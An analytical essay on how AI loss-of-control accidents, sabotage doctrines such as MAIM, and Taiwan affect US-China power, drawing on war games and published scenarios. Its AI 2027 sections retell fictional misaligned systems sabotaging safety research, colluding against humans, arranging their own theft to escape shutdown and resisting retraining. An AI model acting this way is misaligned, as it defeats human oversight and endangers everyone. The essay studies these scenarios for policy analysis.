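If the United States lost control of an AI system and soon shut it down, China would probably gain some ground. If the system also damaged Chinese networks, China could end up with less power than before, even if its share of world power grew. The same would apply to the United States if China lost control. If AI took over from both governments, neither would have any power left. CNAS (2026) lists large-scale misalignment or loss of control among five ways AGI could shift power between the two countries, alongside economic growth, influence over information, new weapons and political effects.

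The outcome depends on how far the harm spreads, whether people recover control, and whom the rival blames.

### A larger share of less power

Suppose country A has 60 units of power and country B has 40, where a unit stands for some mixture of wealth, weapons and influence. These numbers are invented. A then loses control of an AI system, which reduces its power by 20 units. The table shows how B fares if it gains or loses different amounts.

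| What happens to B | A's power | B's power | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| B wins 5 units of business from A's customers | 40 | 45 | 53% |
| B is unaffected | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| B loses 10 | 40 | 30 | 43% |
| B loses 15 | 40 | 25 | 38% |

If the harm stays inside A, A loses a third of its power and B draws level without adding a ship or factory. If the harm also reaches B, B's share of their combined power rises only if B loses less than a third of its own power, or 13.3 units. If B loses 10 units, its share rises, but it is a quarter weaker than before. If B loses 15, its share falls from 40% to 38%.

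Political scientists distinguish absolute gains and losses, which are changes in what a state has, from relative ones, which are changes compared with a rival. Relative power matters more if B expects to fight A or bargain with it, while absolute power matters more if B has to feed its people or fight a rogue AI. Mateusz similarly argues that racing can leave both countries worse off even if one gains power over the other.

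A third country can gain too. If it had 10 units and the failure didn't affect it, its share of the three countries' power would rise from 9% to 13% in the last case in the table.

### If the country contains the failure

A company that found one of its systems out of control would have to switch it off, and perhaps every other system it had trained the same way. The country would lose output while firms went without the AI they relied on, and time while researchers looked for the fault. It would also lose the trust of customers and allies.

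Lost output doesn't help a rival much unless the rival can sell a replacement. Lost time helps more, and a later section covers how quickly a rival could catch a leader that had stopped. The effect of lost trust is harder to predict. A German hospital that stopped using an American model might switch to a Chinese one, or it might decide that AI was too risky and use neither.

The Hugging Face intrusion was a small failure of this kind, and it had no obvious effect on the balance of power. CSIS's *Red Kraken* notes that one day after OpenAI revealed its part in the attack, Xi Jinping gave a speech presenting Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order. A worse American accident might have made Chinese leadership more attractive to other countries.

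Many small accidents could matter more than one large one. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) compares developing advanced AI to a sprint and using it to a marathon. Over the marathon, each country's total gain is the benefits of AI minus the harm from its accidents. Jackson expects accidents to keep happening, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that they are inevitable in systems with complicated interactions and little slack. A country that is slower to develop advanced AI could therefore still gain more from it in the long run by handling accidents better.

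Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up that starts late but loses 5% less to accidents than the leader. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and that the leader loses 90 of this to accidents and the runner-up 85.5. The leader then gains 10 a year and the runner-up 14.5. If the runner-up starts six months late, its total gain overtakes the leader's about 19 months after the leader started. If the leader's accident losses are 102 a year and the runner-up's are still 5% lower, the leader loses 2 a year overall while the runner-up gains about 3.

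The result depends heavily on accidents cancelling most of the benefits. If they reduced the leader's benefits by only 10 a year, the same 5% advantage would take about 90 years to make up for the late start. Jackson's argument is therefore strong if accidents are frequent and damaging, but weak in a safer world. Still, as Jackson points out, neither the American AI Action Plan nor China's Five-Year Plan treats skill at managing AI risk as a source of national advantage.

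Great powers have recovered from contained failures before. In January 1986 the American space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven, and the United States flew no shuttles for 32 months. The Soviet Union launched the first part of its Mir space station three weeks after the accident. The balance of power hardly changed, because the shuttle was a small part of American strength. A country that relied on AI to do most of its research and run its power grid would find it much harder to go without that AI for 32 months.

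### Did Chernobyl weaken the Soviet Union?

Chernobyl is the best-known case of an accident weakening a great power. On 26 April 1986, three months after the Challenger disaster, operators running a safety test lost control of a reactor at the nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. The reactor exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government didn't announce the accident nationally until almost three days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader at the time, wrote 20 years later that Chernobyl was "perhaps the real cause" of the Soviet Union's collapse in 1991.

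This view has some merit. The government had to move more than 100,000 people that year and spent billions of roubles on the clean-up. The cover-up also discredited officials, strengthened Gorbachev's case for more open government and angered people in Ukraine and Belarus, where environmental protest contributed to demands for independence.

But the Soviet economy was already stagnating, and the price of oil, its most important export, roughly halved in early 1986. The army was stuck fighting in Afghanistan. The Baltic republics, which led the push for independence, had wanted it since Stalin annexed them in 1940. Gorbachev also had a reason to blame Chernobyl for the collapse, since many Russians blamed his reforms. The accident probably hastened the collapse by destroying trust in the government, but it did little direct damage to Soviet power. The Soviet nuclear arsenal peaked at about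 the time of the accident.

The Soviet Union kept using nuclear power after the Chernobyl disaster. It restarted the plant's other three reactors within two years because it needed the electricity, and Ukraine ran the last of them until December 2000. A government that depended on AI might be just as quick to switch it back on after losing control of it.

The United States gained greatly when the Soviet Union broke up, but mostly for reasons unrelated to Chernobyl. In the short run, the accident hurt America's allies. Fallout contaminated farmland in Western Europe, and nuclear power lost public support in countries whose reactors had worked safely. Italy closed its plants after a referendum in 1987.

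Chernobyl is an imperfect guide to AI, because a reactor can't copy itself or hide from the people trying to shut it down. The Soviet cover-up is the most useful part of the comparison. A government that concealed an AI accident would risk foreigners discovering it first, as the Swedes did with Chernobyl, and its later statements would be harder to believe.

### When the harm crosses borders

If a rogue system spreads abroad, each country's losses depend partly on how much it relies on AI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the system disables half of all AI-run work in both countries. If 40% of A's power and 25% of B's depends on AI, A loses 12 of its 60 units of power and B loses 5 of its 40, so B's share rises from 40% to 42%. If the percentages are swapped, A loses 7.5 units and B loses 8, so B's share falls to 38% even though the accident began in A.

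It isn't clear which country is more exposed. American companies are the main users of American closed models, so a hidden fault in one of them would harm the United States first. China has far more industrial robots, so a system that could take them over would do more damage there. A fault in a popular open-weight model could hurt both countries. Jeffrey Ding sees widespread adoption as the main route to national power, but it also increases how much a country can lose.

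A country can't protect itself simply by using less AI. A rogue system that attacked ordinary computers would do the most harm where defences were weakest. Jackson warns that in the worst scenarios, countries that use little AI would suffer from other people's accidents without any benefits to offset the harm. An engineered virus would spread whether or not its victims used AI, so *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes better disease surveillance and early warning, among other measures.

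### Whom would the rival blame?

As the Hugging Face intrusion suggested, Chinese investigators could easily mistake a rogue American AI's attack for one by the American government. The AI might choose the same targets as a spy agency, since passwords and network access are useful to both.

Another invented example shows how hard it would be to change investigators' minds. Suppose Chinese investigators believe that nine in ten serious intrusions from American servers are government operations and the rest are AI accidents. They then find one with strange features, such as targeting a chain of bakeries as well as a ministry. If such features are five times as likely in an accident as in a government operation, the odds of a government operation fall from 9:1 to 9:5. The investigators should still think there is a 64% chance that the American government did it.

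An American denial wouldn't help much, because Washington would also deny a deliberate attack. Washington could offer better evidence by handing over the system's records, but these might reveal secrets about American AI. Shutting down its own data centres would also be convincing, since a government that had just launched an attack would be unlikely to give up its own computing power.

Mistaking an accident for an attack can turn a relative gain into a loss for everyone. In the earlier example, a contained failure left both countries with 40 units. If B made this mistake and retaliated, and the fighting destroyed another 10 units on each side, B would keep its 50% share but lose a quarter of its power.

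American officials have rehearsed a crisis of this kind. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players act as the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. Each two-hour exercise has two turns, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario that began in spring 2025. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four groups, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest.

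In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take control of factories, and nobody knows their goals.

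The players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected:

- **China.** They would treat the attack as an act of war and move quickly to stop China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists.** They would build a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- **A rogue AI.** They would work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

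The players thought these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly send forces towards Taiwan while asking Beijing for deep cooperation. They did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing to disable dangerous robots. But uncertainty about further attacks led the players to favour more aggressive action.

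By the second turn, all four groups considered international cooperation, including with China, vital and thought it would help to have a back channel on rogue AI already in place. They also wanted to attack the AI but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the world's telecommunications, so the United States might not be able to trust the channels it needed to coordinate a response.

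The exercise is useful evidence of how American officials and analysts think about such a crisis, but it made cooperation look easier than it would be. Nobody played the Chinese government, which might have suspected a trick. The designers also told the players the true cause after a week, when real officials might still be arguing about it. If the president had already sent the navy towards Taiwan, Beijing would have had good reason to distrust a sudden request for help.

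### If nobody regains control

A superintelligence that escaped control could rule over states or, as Rendall and colleagues put it, "might itself become the hierarch". The country that built it would then be as powerless as its rival.

*AI 2027* tells a detailed story of how this could happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published it in April 2025. They say they wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next. The story follows the fictional American company OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, and has two endings.

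In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best system, Agent-4, is working against them. Adding random noise to it makes it better at some safety research, as if it had been using its intelligence to sabotage that work. DeepCent is only two months behind. In the scenario's race ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4.

Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most of the American government. China's leader, frightened by the evidence of misalignment and by the American lead, offers large concessions for a pause. The president refuses because the United States is winning.

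By 2028, only DeepCent's misaligned system understands what Agent-5 is doing. The two systems have different goals but agree to support each other against people. Each helps persuade its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both governments let AI run a vast expansion of robot factories. In 2029 the systems propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, will replace them both. The governments believe that Consensus-1 wants both nations to flourish, but it serves a compromise between the two systems' goals. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

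The two countries' arsenals were roughly equal in 2029, but neither government had any real power left, because the AI systems running both armies were on the same side.

The other ending of *AI 2027* shows how one country could gain from its rival's loss of control. The United States slows down, switches to systems that people can monitor better and builds a superintelligence that obeys a small American committee. China's superintelligence is misaligned, but it is less capable and has less compute, so the United States makes a favourable deal with it, offering the Chinese AI resources in deep space in return for its cooperation. The gain depends on the United States having an AI that is both stronger and under control, and even then the American public has to trust the committee.

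### Would a rogue AI change sides?

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a sequel from the AI Futures Project, explores what Agent-4 might do if it expected OpenBrain to shut it down. It could copy itself onto stolen servers, but then it would have little computing power and no allies. Instead, it uses its role in OpenBrain's security to let Chinese hackers steal a copy. DeepCent's misaligned system studies the stolen copy and secretly joins forces with it. Chinese AI improves so quickly that the United States falls behind for the first time.

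The US government orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, and DeepCent later freezes its copies too. But Agent-4 has already escaped. It publishes its parameters and offers its services to dozens of governments, telling them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using it. The United States responds with sanctions, and offers 15% of its AI compute to countries that let American inspectors check their data centres. After an Iranian drone attack on an American company's data centre, the AI systems negotiate a settlement that leaves people the Earth and a quarter of space.

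China seems to gain from America's loss of control at first, since it gets a better AI without having to develop it. But that AI is misaligned. This part of the story is plausible even without a secret alliance, because a government might keep using a stolen model that seemed to work.

The deals between AI systems are more doubtful. In *AI 2027 Response*, a reply to the original story, Gatlen accepts that the systems might want to cooperate but doubts that they could. A weaker AI couldn't easily check whether a much smarter one was cheating in the design of their joint successor. A system's values also depend on its whole network, so combining two sets of values might take years, and people might notice or build something better in the meantime.

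Gatlen suggests a simpler bargain. Suppose that fighting would give the American system a 40% chance of winning and the Chinese system 10%, with a 50% chance that both are destroyed. If they instead drew lots and the loser deleted itself, each could double its chance of surviving, to 80% for the American system and 20% for the Chinese one. But the winner would have to verify the deletion, and no stronger authority could enforce the result.

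Early in the sequel's story, neither system can seize power alone and each still needs the other, which is a reasonable basis for a temporary alliance. Their later deal depends much more on their ability to build a successor that both could trust.

It is also doubtful that governments would accept a rogue AI's offer. They might suspect an American trap, and they would need many chips to run the system. The AI would have to hide its goals from everyone who examined it and resist retraining. If its hosts could retrain it, they might gain a powerful AI and keep control of it. Kokotajlo himself found the sequel's pattern of upheaval and a grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", and thought the United States might have kept racing or a world war might have broken out.

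### The rival's choices

A country whose rival had lost control of its AI could help the rival, exploit the failure, copy the rival's new precautions or speed up its own AI work. Its best choice would depend on whether it cared more about its absolute power or its power relative to the rival.

In the earlier invented example, country A has 60 units and country B has 40. Suppose A loses control of its AI. If B does nothing, A loses 20 units, and there is a 30% chance that the rogue system spreads and B loses 15. If B helps, it gives up 1 unit, A loses 10 instead of 20, and the chance of spread falls to 10%.

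| B's choice | B's expected power | B's expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 35.5 | 47% |
| Help | 37.5 | 43% |

Helping A would leave B stronger than refusing would, but with a smaller share of power, because it would also rescue A. A government that cared mainly about its position against its rival would therefore refuse. The case for helping gets stronger as the AI becomes more likely to spread, and it would be overwhelming if the AI were likely to take over.

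Help could also reveal secrets, such as how B detects intruders. European officials faced this problem in exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France that simulated criminals using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that the officials debated whether to share intelligence about the threat only with trusted allies or also with potential adversaries.

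Exploiting the failure could mean anything from recruiting the other country's customers to attacking Taiwan while American networks were down. The players in the Robot Insurgency exercise worried about such opportunism and wanted ways to deter it. But exploitation could backfire. A cyberattack might disable the systems that A was using to contain its AI, and A might then blame B for the whole disaster. (The next section considers attacks meant to stop a rival's AI programme.)

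Copying precautions is usually the safest way to benefit. Jackson notes that late adopters of a technology can learn from early adopters' mistakes while the early adopters bear the consequences. But a rival can do this only if the first country explains what went wrong and the rival believes the same thing could happen to it. After Chernobyl, Western governments could point out that their reactors had a different design, but nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War still founded an association in 1989 to compare safety practices. Chinese and American AI models are much more alike than those reactors were, so a fault in one country's training methods might well exist in the other's.

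A country would be most tempted to speed up if it was close behind and thought its own AI was safe. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a related split among players in another RAND exercise. In that scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and an American company then says that it has built AGI. Players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. An accident abroad might not unite the two groups, since each could see it as support for what it already believed.

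A country's expectations about its rival also affect whether it contains the failure in time. If American officials thought China would use a shutdown to take the lead, they would have reason to wait for better evidence before ordering one, as the committee does in *AI 2027*. The European exercises suggest another reason for delay, because acting against a state-backed company meant admitting a mistake and accepting the consequences. If the system spread to China during the delay, China's readiness to exploit an American failure would have helped cause China's own losses.

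## Would a state attack a rival's AI programme to stop it?

The United States or China might well sabotage the other's AI work in secret. Neither is likely to bomb the other's data centres, because both have nuclear weapons and neither could be confident that bombing would stop the work. The risk would rise if one government became convinced that the other was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

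A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor for this reason in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test, but decided against it.

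### When would an attack look worthwhile?

A state that expects to weaken has to compare attacking now with the best deal it can get later. Suppose China thinks the United States is close to building superintelligence. Attacking the American programme is the better choice if

*s* × (*N* − *L*) > *C*.

Here *N* is the value of China's present position, *L* is the value of the best deal it could expect once the United States had superintelligence, *s* is the chance that an attack would stop the programme, and *C* is the expected harm to China from attacking, including retaliation.

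With invented values of 40 for *N*, 10 for *L* and 50% for *s*, an attack would save China 15 points on average. Sabotage by hackers would be worthwhile if it set China back 5 points. A missile strike with a 10% risk of starting a nuclear war would not be worthwhile if that war set China back 200 points, because the risk alone would mean an average loss of 20 points.

Sabotage would leave China with 20 points on average (25 minus the 5 it would lose by attacking), so an American promise of 25 should prevent it if China trusted the promise. But nothing would force the United States to keep its word once it had superintelligence, which is the same problem the declining state faces in Fearon's example.

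So far the example assumes that China fears only an American victory. If there is also a 20% chance that the American system escapes control and leaves China with nothing, China's expected loss is 32 points, 24 from the victory and 8 from the accident. If China expected to keep 30 points under American dominance, its expected loss would be 16, half of it from the accident.

A Chinese government that feared both an American victory and an AI accident might not be reassured by either stealing the American model or seeing proof that it was safe. Stealing the model would help China avoid defeat but would not prevent an accident, and two countries running the same faulty system could be worse than one. American proof that the system was safe would make an accident less likely, but it would also make an American victory more certain.

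### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments could use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and reason that no government will bid for dominance if it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

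Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering devastating retaliation. But nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliating after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of attacking a rival's AI programme while it is still being built. Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival's superintelligence would endanger other states whether or not the rival kept control of it.

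They describe a series of increasingly severe measures. A government would first spy on the rival's project, then covertly sabotage it, for example by spoiling a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the project's computers, bomb its data centres and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. They also favour putting data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections.

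For MAIM to work, four things have to be true:

- Each government can see roughly how far the other's AI has advanced.
- Both know which kinds of work would provoke an attack.
- Sabotage can stop a project, or at least delay it for a long time.
- The victim responds with restraint and doesn't start a larger war.

### Could a government tell when to attack?

Hendrycks favours drawing the line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that this is too late. If automated research led to superintelligence within days or weeks, a foreign government might not notice in time to act.

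The line is also hard to draw. A model that is better at ordinary programming will usually be better at AI research too. Its developers can't reliably predict its abilities before they train it, and they can add new ones afterwards by giving it better tools. A country could therefore approach the line in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. For example, Alibaba reported that its model ran 33 automated rounds of experiments on itself and gained five points on an index. This was a step towards automated research, but no country would have attacked Alibaba over so small a gain.

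Abecassis also finds the proposal circular. Governments are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage if a rival crosses the line, but without inspections they may not know whether the rival has crossed it. They could threaten something else until the rival let inspectors in, but the rival would have good reason to resist blackmail.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than MAIM assumes. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr think this uncertainty would make MAIM dangerous. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls their prediction that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". The result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which a misunderstanding leads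 to an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tried to find out. Governments could also explain their concerns to each other as the technology changed. Hendrycks and Khoja add that in most projections, automated research would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

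The reply is a good answer to the demand for a precise line, but it doesn't explain how a state would see what its rival is doing. Everyone would know if a cyberattack blacked out half of the United States, whereas a laboratory that went from automating 80% of its research to 95% might look the same from outside. Spies inside the laboratory could help, but their government would have to trust their reports enough to risk a war.

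### Would sabotage stop the project?

Developers save copies of a model throughout its training, so if a rival sabotages the model, they can usually go back to an earlier copy. Destroying hardware would do more lasting damage, but even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to Abecassis. AI chips are spread across many sites with different equipment and operators, who could turn off the power before an attack reached every site. In the war games Abecassis had seen, the US and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed them.

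Bombing faces a similar problem. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that a country could rebuild what it lost, move training elsewhere or put its data centres underground.

Hendrycks and Khoja think these objections underestimate how vulnerable AI projects are. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to bury. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could cut off the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Protecting a project against these threats would take money and time that its developers want to spend on AI.

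They are probably right that a determined state could do serious damage. But causing a delay may do the attacker more harm than good. In the earlier example, suppose China's present position is worth 4 points a year for ten years, and that American superintelligence would reduce this to 1 point a year. An attack that was certain to delay the Americans by one year would save China only 3 points, less than the 5 it would lose by carrying out covert sabotage. A delay would be worth much more if China could use it to catch up or negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM mainly to give governments some years to agree on something more stable.

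An attack can also make a programme harder to find. After Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear work in secret. An American AI project that survived an attack would probably become much more secretive too.

A threat to destroy a project may not persuade a country to give it up. The RAND researchers point out that stopping the project leaves a country about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. Suppose sabotage has a 70% chance of ending the project. The country still has a 30% chance of superintelligence if it carries on, and none if it stops. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could push a country towards safer methods even if it carried on. This is a good answer if the country can give up automated research and keep the rest of its AI industry, but a much weaker one if the country believes it can win only with automated research.

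Abecassis expects governments to escalate their threats if sabotage can't reliably stop an AI project. They may have to threaten to punish a country for pursuing one, for example by attacking its power grid or armed forces. Such threats would be more frightening, but also much more likely to lead to war.

### Would the victim hit back?

Wildeford and Delaney's best objection is that a country could deter sabotage. They note that an American nuclear policy review in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore have to risk nuclear war to disable an American data centre, and its leaders might decide that American dominance was the smaller danger. The United States could strengthen deterrence by threatening massive retaliation, protecting its laboratories and hiding its progress.

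Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, or even on knowing who carried out an attack, because the fear of losing the project deters people from starting it. This doesn't address another of Wildeford and Delaney's concerns, that the attacker would fear what the victim might do next. That fear matters just as much to whether the threat is believable. Secrecy would help a saboteur avoid retaliation, but it could also lead the victim to blame the wrong country. A laboratory that expected sabotage might even mistake an ordinary failed training run for an attack.

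Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a state building superintelligence to dominate everyone else is the aggressor, and that sabotaging its project is self-defence. They expect more governments to accept this as understanding of the technology improves. They say that even a country's allies would have reason to worry if it began fully automated AI research, because they too could suffer if it lost control of the AI. But most governments now regard training an AI model as a normal business activity and bombing a data centre as an act of war. An attacker would have to persuade them that it had acted in self-defence, and might be unable to reveal its evidence.

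Their broader defence is that the dangers MAIM's critics describe come from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM itself. If a rival seemed close to dominance, a frightened government might attack with or without a written doctrine, and an agreed ladder of responses would at least give both sides some warning. This is convincing for governments that already believe a rival's superintelligence would be fatal to them, but Mazarr sees little sign that Washington or Beijing does. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, without a single moment when one country could seize control. If he is right, a public threat to attack could create the fear that the doctrine is supposed to manage.

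Mazarr proposes instead that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI work and make it harder to attack. They would spread out and protect their data centres, keep up with each other's progress and prepare society for AI accidents and misuse. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient American AI industry, along with better defences against enemies who use AI.

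MAIM's supporters want the opposite. They would keep AI projects visible and vulnerable, because they think a rival might interpret a heavily protected data centre as preparation for a bid for dominance. But leaving laboratories exposed invites sabotage and theft, including by criminals. Protection against theft seems worth having under either strategy, since nobody is safer if a terrorist group steals an AI model.

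### How likely is a preventive attack?

In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND set out the conditions that push states towards preventive attack and apply them to three scenarios involving AGI. They conclude that the probability of war is low, and that a country would be more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

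That second finding fits the inequality above. A country that had AGI might expect it to make an attack more effective and retaliation less damaging. A country without it would have to attack before it knew how useful AGI would be, and might face a stronger enemy if the attack failed. The American nuclear monopoly is a partial exception. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear arsenal, but their government refused.

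Rendall and colleagues add that many leaders would probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them slower to prevent an accident but also less likely to start a war. It is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless. But governments did run that risk in the Cuban missile crisis, and they might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

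Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concludes from the RAND paper, in his newsletter Import AI, that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. Predd and colleagues report that in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. That response would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures, which exist partly to catch mistakes.

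Some American analysts want their government to plan for an attack on China's AI programme. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends an exercise in which officials would work out when and how to intervene if China came close to AGI. Jacob Stokes, the former White House official who wrote it, included strikes on Chinese data centres among the options to consider. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, reports that the idea has been widely criticised as reckless. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, warned that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers.

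Planning an exercise is very different from ordering an attack, and a realistic exercise might convince officials that a strike would be a bad idea. But Chinese officials can also read the report, and if they conclude that the United States is preparing to bomb their data centres, they will have more reason to hide them. That would make American intelligence about Chinese AI less reliable.

In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. This shows that a state at war will attack data centres, but it is weak evidence of whether China or the United States would do so in peacetime.

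Covert sabotage is more likely than bombing because it costs less and is easier to deny. Intelligence agencies also routinely spy on foreign technology and prepare cyberattacks. Yet Abecassis asks why, apart from export controls, we don't already see the US and China trying to stop each other's AI programmes. Perhaps neither government is frightened enough, or any sabotage has been too secret or too minor for outsiders to notice.

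### Why Taiwan matters

China could hurt the American AI industry without attacking the United States. Factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, make most of the advanced chips that American developers use. A blockade or invasion of Taiwan could cut off the supply. China would lose less from this than it once would have, because American export controls already deny Chinese companies many of those chips.

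But a blockade would not stop American data centres from running on the chips they already had, which in 2025 gave them about five times the computing performance of China's. It would therefore be a poor way to stop an American project that was weeks from superintelligence. It would make more sense in a race that China expected to last for years, particularly if Chinese factories could supply enough chips in the meantime.

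Although the chip plants increase what China could gain by attacking Taiwan, nuclear weapons increase what it could lose. The United States has deliberately left open whether it would fight for Taiwan, so a Chinese invasion would risk war with a nuclear power. Nuclear weapons also restrain the United States, because its leaders would have to decide whether defending Taiwan was worth risking war with a nuclear-armed China.

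Taiwan's chip factories may also give it some protection. China still buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan, and an invasion could wreck the factories or cut them off from the foreign equipment they need. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to expand domestic production of advanced chips. That would make a blockade of Taiwan less damaging to American AI, but it might also give Washington less reason to defend it.

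A crisis over Taiwan could easily begin for reasons unrelated to AI. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make such a crisis more likely to turn into war. Each government would also consider how losing Taiwan's chips would affect its position when deciding how far to go.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a war game in Paris that connected the two problems. Twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers played *Intelligence Rising*, a game about competition to build AGI. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator said this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Nobody invested in safety that turn. In the game's version of 2027, one team released a powerful AI without knowing whether it was safe, and it escaped and killed everyone.

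The game is very weak evidence about what China would do. Ross Gruetzemacher, the moderator, decided that the export ban raised the odds of invasion, so the result partly reflects the designers' assumptions. The organisation behind the game believes powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous, and it built those beliefs into the rules. Its staff admit the game is a flawed way to predict the future. Gruetzemacher hoped mainly to give players a stronger sense of how quickly things could go wrong.

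Governments have run more serious exercises. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that officials had met in the White House Situation Room to play out American and Chinese moves in an AI race. The details are secret. In the real world, the United States has tightened its chip controls several times since 2022 but has never imposed a total ban, and China has not invaded Taiwan.

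## Can either country slow down without losing ground?

The United States could probably slow its AI development for several months without falling behind China, but this would use up its lead. China would fall further behind if it slowed down, though it could win back much of the lost ground by learning from American models. A longer slowdown would take an agreement between them. So far the two governments have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. American officials say the two presidents also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions.

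### Slowing down within a lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei proposed that developers slow down so that safety research could catch up. He argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead. If American developers had a six-month lead, they could spend up to six months on extra safety work, but any further delay would let China pass them. According to Semafor, he had written in a January essay that democracies must move fast to outpace autocracies, yet carefully to avoid catastrophe.

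The United States leads by three to seven months, so Amodei's rule currently leaves American companies little time to slow down, and they would have to do so together. Competitors who agreed to delay their products might break American competition law, so the government would probably have to approve or order the slowdown.

In November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

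The Global Times's hostile description of Anthropic's proposal as a "Cold War" tactic had some basis. If the United States slows down only while China stays behind, and restricts chips to keep China behind, China gets nothing in return for slowing down too.

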